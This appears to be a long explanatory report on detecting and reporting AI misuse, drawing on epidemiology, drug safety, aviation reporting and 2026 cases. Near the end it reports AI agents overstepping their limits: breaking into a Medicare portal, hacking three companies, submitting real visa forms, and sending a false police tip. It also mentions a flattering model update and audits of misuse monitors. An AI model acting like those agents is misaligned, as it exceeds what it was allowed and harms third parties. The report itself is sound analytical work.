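An audit would answer that question better. Investigators could draw 500 complaints at random, examine the recordings and messages, and decide whether each scammer had used AI. They would learn the share that involved AI to within about four percentage points, apart from cases without enough evidence to decide. A similar audit would have quickly exposed the problem with Amazon's reports, since a random sample of 500 would have contained about two genuine matches.

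Auditors could also measure how much misuse an AI company's monitors miss. With the company's permission, they might open 200 accounts that imitate known frauds without harming anyone. If the monitors caught 120, the detection rate would be about 60%, plus or minus seven percentage points. Repeating the test every few months would show whether a rise in bans came from better detection. Staff who run the monitors should not know which accounts are tests. The result would apply only to techniques the auditors know how to imitate, so it could not show how many cases of a new technique the monitors miss.

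## How few reports are enough to act on

The first published account of AIDS, CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (5 June 1981), described only five patients. They were young gay men whom doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals had treated for a rare lung infection since October 1980. Two had died. The men did not know each other and had no known contacts in common.

Five cases were enough because doctors would have expected almost none. In the United States, this pneumonia was nearly confined to people with severely weakened immune systems, and none of the five patients had an obvious reason to have one. One had been treated for Hodgkin's disease three years earlier, but the autopsy found no trace of it. Lung biopsies confirmed all five diagnoses. The patients also had the same sexual orientation and were treated in the same city within a few months of each other, which suggested a common cause.

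CDC also had evidence from drug orders. The agency was the only American supplier of pentamidine, a drug for this pneumonia, and around the same time the employee who handled orders alerted its scientists to unusual requests. James Curran, who coordinated CDC's task force on the new disease, told Healio (2006) that the requests came from California and New York and were for patients with no cancer or other underlying condition. A doctor with one such patient could have thought it was a fluke, but a single office received the orders from the whole country. A company that hosts an AI model is in a similar position when several customers make the same odd request.

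CDC's first step was also small. It published a short note urging doctors to consider the infection in similar patients, without closing anything or restricting anyone. As CDC's *First Report of AIDS* (2001) recounts, the Los Angeles doctors submitted their report in early May, agency specialists reviewed it, and its publication brought in more cases from New York, San Francisco and elsewhere. CDC then wrote a case definition and started looking for patients. By March 1983 it had issued advice on preventing transmission, although nobody yet knew the cause. Much of the original note was about cytomegalovirus, a common infection that all five men had and that turned out not to be the cause. The mistake did little damage because CDC was mainly asking doctors to pay attention.

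### Thresholds for counts

An agency that tracks many kinds of AI misuse can't study every small cluster this closely. It might instead investigate whenever a category reaches a fixed number of reports. Suppose a category normally produces one report every six months, or 0.5 per quarter. If reports arrive independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of three or more in one quarter:

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%

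Even under that standard, an agency with 100 such categories would get about 1.4 false alarms every quarter. The table compares three thresholds and shows how often each would catch a real fivefold rise, to 2.5 reports per quarter.

| Reports needed | False alarms per quarter, 100 categories | Chance of catching a fivefold rise in a given quarter | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 71% | 1.4 quarters |
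| 3 | 1.4 | 46% | 2.2 quarters |
| 4 | 0.2 | 24% | 4.1 quarters |

Raising the threshold from three reports to four nearly eliminates false alarms but delays the average detection by about six months. No threshold is best for every category, since that delay matters far more for some kinds of misuse than for others.

These figures depend on the baseline, which is a guess for anything new. If the true average were one report per quarter instead of 0.5, a threshold of three would produce eight false alarms per quarter across 100 categories. The figures also hold only if reports are independent, and misuse tends to come in campaigns. If the same average of 0.5 came from one gang that strikes about once every two years and produces four reports each time, the chance of reaching three reports in a quarter would be about 12%. One hundred such categories would then produce 12 alarms per quarter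 without any change in the amount of misuse. Counting campaigns instead of victims removes most of this problem, if investigators can tell which victims belong together.

Analysts can also fool themselves by choosing the category after seeing the reports. Among 200 assorted frauds, somebody will always find three that share a detail, such as a call about a parcel on a Tuesday. It is safer to use the first three reports to define the pattern, then look for it in other reports. The Los Angeles cases passed this kind of test when doctors in other cities recognised the same illness.

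### What an absence of reports can prove

Suppose a chatbot service has a million user-months of activity (one user-month is one person using the service for one month) and receives no reports of a particular misuse. The rule of three shows how common the misuse could still be. If the average were three reports, the chance of receiving none would be e^(−3), or 5%, so a higher average is unlikely:

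highest plausible rate = 3 / (exposure × reporting probability)

Suppose a service receives no reports over one million user-months. If every case led to a report, the upper limit would be three cases per million user-months. If only 5% of cases led to a report, the limit would be 3 / (1,000,000 × 0.05), or 60 per million user-months, so the service could have had 60 cases without receiving a report. At a reporting probability of 0.5%, it could have had 600.

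If 5% of cases are reported, a service needs 60 million user-months without a report to rule out a rate above one case per million user-months. A service with 100 million monthly users collects that in under three weeks. The weak point is the reporting probability, because nobody can measure it for a misuse that nobody has seen. If victims can't recognise the misuse at all, the probability is close to zero, and a lack of reports is very little evidence that the misuse is rare, however many users the service has.

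### Comparing one tool with all the others

Drug regulators have worked for decades with voluntary reports of unknown completeness. One of their standard tools compares reports with other reports, so it doesn't require a count of users. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) divided the share of a drug's reports that concern a given reaction by the same share for all drugs. The version now common uses all *other* drugs as the comparison group.

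An agency could do the same calculation for AI tools. In this invented example, it has 2,000 misuse reports, and 100 of them concern one voice-cloning tool.

| | Fake calls from a hospital | Other misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This tool | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| All other tools | 38 | 1,862 | 1,900 |

proportional reporting ratio = (6 / 100) / (38 / 1,900) = 6% / 2% = 3

Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. It is 5.3 here with the usual correction for small numbers, so the tool meets all three criteria and somebody should investigate. With five hospital calls instead of six, chi-squared would be 2.8 and there would be no signal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 6.9, so the excess could be slight or very large.

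When Evans and colleagues applied these criteria to 15 new drugs in the UK's database of suspected side effects, they found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably due to the patient's illness, and 17%, or about 80, needed further work, which is a manageable number for a national regulator. The criteria are still in use, sometimes with additions. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan, uses the same three minimums and adds a correction for the number of drug-reaction pairs it tests.

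AI use grows quickly, and the method can handle that growth. If the voice-cloning tool doubles its users and all its reports double, the ratio stays at 3. But the ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If a copyright dispute brought in 400 more reports about the tool, hospital calls would fall from 6% of its reports to 1.2%, the ratio would drop to 0.6, and the signal would disappear even though the calls continued. EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, uses the careful name "signals of disproportionate reporting" for its results, since they show unusual reporting without establishing whether the drug itself is unusual.

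AI incident data would need to improve a great deal before anyone could use this test. Each report would have to name the tool, which victims of voice cloning can seldom do, and reporters would have to use the same categories of misuse. The test would also need many more reports. It requires three incidents involving the same system and the same kind of harm, but if the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,780 incidents were spread over 100 systems and 50 kinds of harm, they would average about one incident for every three combinations.

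### Testing reports as they arrive

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the data once. An official who checks after every report and stops at the first significant result will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests that allow constant checking. The aim is to find groups that a system harms more than others, using only the reports people choose to send in.

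The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. An alarm means the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users, where the analyst chooses β. If women over 65 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants and β is 2, the test checks for evidence that they send more than 20% of the complaints.

In one version of the test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new report coming from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group sent exactly 20% of reports. If the gambler stakes 10% of their money each time, they gain 40% after each report from the group and lose 10% after each report from anyone else. If the group sends 20% of reports or fewer, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. Reaching $10 is therefore good evidence that the group sends more than 20% of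 reports, however often the official checks.

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. To keep the overall risk at 10% with 29 groups, the gambler must reach $290 on one of them. Because winnings compound, the number of reports needed grows much more slowly than the target. If the group actually sends half of all reports, the gambler reaches $10 after about 20 reports, $290 after about 49, and the $1,150 needed for 115 groups after about 61. The researchers' version also adjusts the stake as reports come in. On their vaccine data, the correction delayed the alarm only slightly.

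### The assumption about who reports

A group might send many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. The test cannot separate the two, so Dai and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If no group's ratio is more than *b* times the average, then an alarm implies:

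the group's risk of harm / average risk ≥ β / *b*

For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% (*b* = 1.25) and a group passes the test at β = 1.75, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. If some groups report twice as readily as average, a group could pass the same test without suffering any extra harm.

A second version of the argument accounts for false reports. Suppose a group's unharmed members report at the average rate for the whole population, and its harmed members report at twice that rate. If the group passes the test at β = 1.5, at least half of its members must have been harmed. These rates can't be calculated from the reports, so someone has to estimate them from other evidence or defend a guess.

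### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues replayed reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, that Americans and their doctors submitted after COVID-19 vaccinations in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2, which assumes that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. They tried the betting test and two simpler tests that count each group's reports, one with a strict guarantee against false alarms and the other with an approximate one.

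| Reports needed (date of alarm) | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Strict counting test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Approximate counting test | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |

All three tests correctly picked out young men, using fewer reports than the studies that later established the pattern. At β = 3, the betting test still needed only 80 reports. But the number needed depended on the order of the reports. Across 100 shuffles, the betting test raised an alarm within 100 reports about 80 times, and the strict counting test only about 20 times.

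The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that an official in 2021 might have known too, because doctors had published case studies of a few patients early that year. The first warning would again have come from doctors who noticed something odd, and the test would then have shown who was most at risk.

Mortgages were a harder case. In 2021 journalists at The Markup found racial disparities in American loan approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used the same 2019 data for three large lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as denying a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so they simulated them under three reporting patterns. The table gives average results for the betting test.

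| Who complains | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was denied | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

When complaints were less trustworthy, the alarm came sooner, but the group identified tended to be less severely harmed. Similarly, the approximate counting test usually needed far fewer reports, but in one setting the groups it flagged first had a true risk only 5% above average. The strict counting test was slower than the betting test throughout, and in one setting it raised no alarm in the first 40,000 reports.

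Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait up to 26 times longer, so the researchers advise starting with a low value and increasing it, which their method allows. The test requires hundreds or thousands of reports, so it is unsuitable for a misuse with three known cases. It works better for finding out who is suffering most from an established misuse, such as investment scams.

### Aggregated individual reporting

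*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people affected by a specific AI system should be able to report bad experiences to an administrator. The administrator would combine the reports over time and take a particular action when they show a particular pattern. For example, a hospital might collect doctors' complaints about software that writes up appointments, and restrict its use in maternity care if errors about pregnancy recur.

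Under the proposal, each report concerns one person's experience of one named system, unlike in the AI Incident Database. The proposal also differs from a complaints desk such as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's, which forwards complaints to the bank concerned and requires a reply. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the bureau's complaints as a whole, although outside academics have found troubling trends in them. Vaccine regulators, by contrast, look for side effects that appear more often than expected.

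An informal version of the idea worked in April 2025, when ChatGPT users filled social media with examples of a new model flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. The flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. But reports on Reddit of people developing spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT brought no comparable response. The researchers suspect this is partly because Reddit presents such stories one by one, without showing how many people share the problem.

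The choice of administrator also matters. A developer can fix its own product but may ignore or hide the results, while an outside group has less information and often runs out of money. As of mid-2025, the researchers knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. For early detection, the most valuable part of the proposal is probably committing in advance to which pattern will lead to which action, because an administrator that has promised to act on five reports will find it harder to explain away the fifth.

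### When the reports concern attackers

Both papers mainly consider people who use a system and find that it treats them badly. But a victim of misuse who loses money to a cloned voice has probably never used the tool that made it and can't name it, so they can't report it to the right administrator. The test also requires knowing each group's share of the people at risk, and nobody has a list of the people a fraudster might call.

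Even a clear difference between groups would mean something else in misuse reports than it does for a loan system, where a higher rejection rate for older applicants probably means the system is at fault. If older people send most of the reports about cloned voices, the likely reason is that fraudsters prefer to call them. A charity could use that finding to decide whom to warn, but the developer would learn little from it about its safeguards.

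Campaigns also undermine the statistics. A single gang with a list of pensioners' phone numbers could easily cause 17 consecutive reports from that group, enough to take the gambler in the betting example past $290. The alarm would correctly indicate that pensioners were being harmed, but it would be evidence of little beyond that gang's activity.

Evidence of misuse usually loses its value faster than evidence of a software fault, because offenders change methods while faulty software keeps making the same mistake. An agency that waits for 60 reports may end up with an accurate description of methods that offenders no longer use. Offenders who know the threshold can also stay below it, for instance by rotating between three services so that each receives only two reports. Agencies should therefore keep exact thresholds confidential and combine reports across services.

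A single confirmed case of misuse can be very informative. A successful intrusion by an unsupervised agent proves that the method works and that other people can copy it, whereas a strange answer from a chatbot may never recur.

### When one case is enough

For a few diseases, a single case is enough for health officials to act on. Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, the 197 parties must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. They must do so within 24 hours of assessing the information.

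This rule makes sense because smallpox no longer circulates, so even one real case is more than the expected number, which is zero. A delay of a few weeks could also allow one case to become thousands. The rule applies only to cases that meet WHO's definition, so a doctor's suspicion based on a rash is not enough.

For other events, WHO has countries answer four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Two positive answers require notification, whatever the number of cases. With fewer than two, the country reassesses when it learns more. A similar instrument for AI misuse would cover the first extortion campaign run by an unsupervised agent, because the event would be unexpected and could easily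 spread across borders.

A government's notification to WHO is separate from the declaration of an emergency, which the Director-General decides on after hearing from a committee of experts. Until then, WHO generally may not circulate the notification to other countries. A government can therefore report one case without immediately putting its trade and tourism at risk. Rules for AI could also separate notification from the decision to act. The pre-harm triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, would be good candidates for notification after a single case, and any decision to restrict a model could come later.

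### A rule for deciding

Five pneumonia cases, three fraud reports and one case of smallpox can all be sensible thresholds, because the number of reports is only one consideration. A simple rule from decision theory includes the others:

act if probability × avoidable loss > cost of acting

The probability is how likely the reports are to describe a real and continuing problem, and the avoidable loss is the part of the harm that the action would prevent. If thieves are already running a stolen model on their own computers, suspending the original prevents almost no harm, however serious the theft.

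The table applies the rule to two invented cases. In the first, a single report suggests that someone is using a model to develop a biological weapon. In the second, three reports suggest a new scam that uses cloned voices to collect payment on fake hospital bills.

| | Weapon: one report | Scam: three reports |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the problem is real | 1% | 30% |
| Avoidable loss | $2 billion | $1 million |
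| Probability × avoidable loss | $20 million | $300,000 |
| Cheap action | Search company logs: $200,000 | Telephone the victims: $5,000 |
| Decision | Act | Act |
| Expensive action | Suspend the model for a week: $100 million | Run a national warning campaign: $500,000 |
| Decision | Not yet | Not yet |

The weapon report is much less likely to be true than the scam report, yet it justifies spending 40 times as much on the first step. Investigators should search the logs even if the chance that the weapon report is true is one in 10,000. Suspending the model requires a probability of 5%, so the company should suspend it if the search finds a matching conversation that raises the probability to 20%. The scam campaign requires a probability of 50%, so it is worth running if the victims' accounts agree and raise the probability of a new scam to 80%.

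The number of reports needed therefore depends on the action. CDC followed much the same sequence with AIDS. It issued a note to doctors on the basis of five cases, then gave national advice based on evidence the note had helped to gather.

The rule is easy to abuse when the possible loss is enormous. Anyone who claims that a trillion dollars is at stake can justify a $200,000 investigation at a probability of one in five million, and nobody can estimate such a probability from one report. Officials can test their estimates by writing them down and checking them later. If they give 300 reports a 1% chance each and none proves true, then by the rule of three, 1% was probably too high. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that some of the most important estimates will never be checked this way. For those, officials should rely less on the product of probability and loss, and more on whether a cheap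 investigation could show whether the report is true.

### Alarm fatigue

The main drawback of a low threshold may be its effect on the people who respond. Suppose, with the 100 categories from earlier, two new kinds of misuse emerge each year and both eventually set off an alarm. With a threshold of two reports, investigators would also face about 36 false alarms a year, so only one alarm in 19 would be real. With a threshold of three, about one in four would be real.

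Investigators who find nothing behind 18 of every 19 alarms will start to skim. If they ignored half the alarms, a threshold of two reports would catch a fivefold rise in a given quarter only 36% of the time. A threshold of three would catch it 46% of the time if investigators checked every alarm.

This is a good argument against a low threshold for every category, but not against single-case triggers. A short list of grave events that almost never happen will produce few alarms, true or false. The agency can set a threshold of one for those events and four or more for familiar scams. It can also screen out known patterns before a person reviews them, which would have removed 70% of the signals in the British drug data. Finally, it can cap the number of investigations. If staff can investigate ten clusters properly each quarter, they should rank the clusters by probability × avoidable loss,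 take the top ten, and check a few of the rejected ones at random to see what the ranking misses.

### Deliberate false reports

A low threshold also makes a surveillance system easy to manipulate. If three reports trigger an investigation, a competitor can trigger one by filing reports from three email addresses. A fraudster might report an imaginary scam to keep investigators busy, or blame a rival gang's tool. Dai, Raji and their co-authors acknowledge this danger and compare it to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product's page with hostile reviews.

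The statistical test offers limited protection against false reports. With β set at 2, it tolerates false reports from a group at up to twice the average reporting rate. Above that rate, the group can set off the alarm without having suffered any harm. An organised campaign could exceed the limit in an afternoon, particularly if the system normally receives only a few reports a week and the organisers use a language model to word each complaint differently.

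Evidence that is hard to fake is a better defence against false reports. An agency could give full weight only to reports with a bank record, a police reference number or a conversation that matches the company's logs, and verify a random sample of the rest. It should not discard the rest, because genuine victims often have no documents and every extra requirement discourages some of them from reporting. Unverified reports would justify only a few telephone calls, so a false one could waste a few hours of an investigator's time but couldn't get a product suspended.

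Independent sources provide the strongest protection against false reports. To fake the pattern that CDC saw in 1981, someone would have needed to forge lung biopsies at three hospitals and get doctors in New York to order an obscure drug. For AI misuse, the equivalent would be a bank's fraud claims that match an AI company's banned accounts. That match would be far harder to fake than a hundred complaints on a web form.

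## Whether those who know of misuse will report it in time

A bank's fraud claims and an AI company's banned accounts can confirm each other only if people at both organizations pass on what they know. People disagree about how to make that happen. Some favor legal duties and fines, and there is evidence for this approach. After a US law required online platforms to report child sex trafficking, platforms' reports rose more than twelvefold in two years. Others think punishment teaches people to write less down, and would instead offer confidentiality and protection from liability. AI companies have so far mostly decided for themselves, case by case, whom to tell, and in 2026 that went badly several times.

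### Why doctors do not report side effects

Drug regulators have long faced the problem that doctors can report a suspected side effect at any time but usually don't. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Due, 2024) gives 90 to 95% as the usual range of estimates.

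In the 1970s the drug-safety researcher W.H.W. Inman drew up a list of "deadly sins" that keep doctors from reporting. Later researchers extended it, and Due describes nine. The right-hand column below shows how each might appear among people who come across AI misuse.

| Reason | In a doctor | In someone who sees AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Does not know how to report | A bank's fraud desk has never heard of a place to send such cases |
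| Lethargy | Never makes it a priority | An investigator closes the account and moves on |
| Diffidence | Fears looking foolish over a mere suspicion | An analyst has only some odd comments in the code |
| Insecurity | Hesitates to call the event a side effect | A reviewer can't tell a plan from a short story |
| Indifference | Thinks one case will not matter | A police officer sees one scam among thousands |
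| Complacency | Believes that drugs on the market are safe | Staff trust the model's safeguards |
| Fear | Expects a lawsuit | A company expects to meet its own report in court |
| Guilt | Wants to forget having harmed a patient | The team that approved a release wants to move on |
| Ambition | Saves up cases for a publication | A security firm saves the case for its annual report |

According to Due, a 2009 review found that ignorance contributed to 95% of the failures it examined and lethargy to 72%. Diffidence, indifference and insecurity each contributed to at least 67%. In a 2023 update, those three fell to 45%, 28% and 34%, but ignorance and lethargy were still the most common factors.

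Fines and legal protection both act on fear, which is not among the leading reasons for not reporting. For bank clerks, police officers and others who see AI misuse from outside, a well-known address, a two-minute form and a reply would probably do more than any penalty. Fear is likely to matter more for developers because an AI company that reports misuse is often describing a failure of its own product, whereas a doctor who reports a problem with a drug did not make it.

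Due's main argument concerns ambiguous cases. Anyone deciding whether to report a strange event risks either raising a false alarm or missing a real problem, and the decision depends on which error they mind more. Due thinks doctors are too reluctant to report single cases because medicine teaches them to distrust anecdotes. Drug-safety staff answer with the slogan "when in doubt, report". An AI company that wants to be sure before it tells anyone has made the opposite choice, perhaps without realizing it.

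Partial reporting can still be useful. Voluntary reports have led regulators to remove several dangerous drugs from the market, including the cholesterol drug cerivastatin. However, a drug's side effects stay the same while reports accumulate, unlike an offender's methods.

### What silence costs a company

Suppose a developer discovers a reportable incident in California, where the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, and thinks the state has a 20% chance of finding out on its own.

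expected fine = 20% × $1 million = $200,000

A company that reports misuse has to pay lawyers and engineers to prepare the report, and it may lose customers or face lawsuits from victims. Suppose this costs $2 million, while the fine for not reporting is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. The expected fine is then $200,000, so silence is cheaper by $1.8 million. Silence would be cheaper even if discovery were certain. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine would have to reach $10 million before it alone justified reporting.

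The fine is seldom the whole penalty, however. A company that hid an incident also faces angrier customers, juries and legislators. A fuller rule is:

report if cost of reporting < chance of discovery × (fine + other losses from exposure)

The table assumes that these other losses are $4 million. All the figures are invented.

| | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
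| Starting point | $2.0 million | 20% × $5 million = $1.0 million | Silence |
| Fine rises to $10 million | $2.0 million | 20% × $14 million = $2.8 million | Report |
| Audits raise the chance of discovery to 35% | $2.0 million | 35% × $5 million = $1.75 million | Silence |
| Legal protection lowers the cost of reporting | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | Silence |
| Audits and legal protection together | $1.2 million | $1.75 million | Report |

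In this example, audits and legal protection work only when combined, so arguing for one over the other may be wasted effort. A large enough fine also works. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, or an expected $60 million if the chance of discovery is 20%. A regulator might impose far less, however.

A well-known developer may lose much more than $4 million from exposure, which helps explain why companies sometimes disclose incidents that no law covers. Companies listed in the United States face some added pressure from investors, because they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026 and would come under that rule once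 listed. However, a new kind of misuse with five victims is unlikely to be material to a company of that size.

The arithmetic also holds only if the developer already knows about the incident. Because the state deadlines depend on what a developer knows, it can save even more money by monitoring less. Any scheme of fines therefore needs outside checks on monitoring, such as the Illinois audits.

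### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation offers the best-known alternative to fines. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

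The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to the space agency NASA a year later, because pilots were unwilling to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove the names before anyone else reads it. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it waives the penalty, provided the person reported within ten days and the violation was unintentional. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

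NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a neutral party. The reports cannot show how often a problem occurs because, as NASA warns users, they come from people who chose to send them. The volume of reports also does not establish how many crashes the system prevented, since training, aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

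The effect could be weaker at AI companies than among pilots. A pilot may die in the next accident, whereas a developer's staff are rarely among the victims of misuse. A pilot can also decide alone to file a report, while an analyst at an AI company usually needs permission from managers and lawyers. The closest equivalent would let employees report directly and would protect them as well as the company.

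The limits of the aviation scheme are worth copying too. A safe harbour for AI could waive the fine for a developer's honest lapse, such as a monitor that failed for a week, if the developer reported it promptly. The customer who committed the misuse could still be prosecuted, and a developer that knew and kept quiet would not be covered. Because the aviation scheme excludes accidents, its record supports protection for near misses much better than for incidents in which people died.

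### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, two at home and six at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. The company did not tell them because it did not see "credible and imminent planning". The attacker used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

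Nobody has published the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge whether they amounted to misuse or only alarming talk. The province has sued OpenAI in California. The suit alleges that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the reviewers overcame diffidence and indifference, but the managers who had the final decision did not pass on their warning.

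The province's lawyers also claim that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. It might have, but police had already answered several calls to the home about the attacker's mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. An acquaintance of the attacker may have known far more than OpenAI did. US prosecutors charged the acquaintance in October, alleging that the two had discussed the preparations since November 2025 and that the acquaintance told nobody.

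OpenAI began changing its practice before the attack and continued afterward. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria. A referral no longer requires the user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

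If the looser criteria were in force before February, a search of old bans might have found the account in time. Solomon asked for such a search after the attack. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister expected OpenAI to recheck previously flagged cases, but that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. According to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him reassessments were already under way. Every company that loosens its reporting criteria should routinely recheck past cases, because it already has the evidence and has already done the first review.

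In October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, and *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that it gave no breakdown. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 200 is at most about one referral per million. That rate could reflect care or timidity. To tell which, readers would need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered, how many days each referral took, and how many referrals the police thought worth pursuing. OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027, which could include these figures.

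A lower threshold for reporting users to the police exposes more harmless people to investigation. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 100 accounts and include one of the five, while a loose rule might refer 2,000 and include four. The police would investigate 1,900 more people to reach three more attackers, and most of those people would have done nothing worse than write something ugly. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes the push for more police reports and would prefer that companies be open about how they decide. A company can keep a fairly strict threshold and still publish it, along with the number of cases above and below it.

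Bill C-34, which Canada's Parliament is considering, would require companies to have crisis protocols for chatbot conversations that involve self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A safety advocate told the agency that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a review of the bill against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights involved.

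Lawsuits have meanwhile given OpenAI reasons to say less. Weichel reports that the company refused to give the province the attacker's chat history. In late October, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), it went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case. Liability for staying silent about a known threat should lead to more referrals. But the case against OpenAI rests on what its own monitoring found, so another company might conclude that not monitoring is safer.

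### How companies disclosed the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, several AI agents did harmful things that nobody had asked them to do. These incidents were not misuse, but companies faced the same decisions about whom to tell and when, so the incidents are evidence about the channels for reporting misuse.

OpenAI reported July's Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office but did not have to report it in California, which suggests that the wording of a reporting duty matters as much as a company's willingness to report. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

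Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats it as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the question unsettled, because the breach caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. Such uncertainty encourages delay, since a company can spend weeks asking its lawyers whether it must report.

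OpenAI handled a second case worse. After discovering that one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. This is close to what Inman's followers call insecurity, because the company held back a suspected case until it could be sure.

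Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form but found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

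Public health agencies have a standard for such delays. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities, and seven days to complete the first response. The table compares the target's first two time limits with approximate intervals for the 2026 incidents. A dash means there is no figure.

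| | Event to detection | Detection to authorities | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | – | – | Under 3 weeks |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | – | About 30 days | – |
| Three companies (Google) | – | – | Nearly 60 days |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | – | – | 120 to 160 days after the first forms |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 50 to 90 days | Under 20 days | 60 to 100 days |
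| 7-1-7 target | 7 days | 1 day | None |

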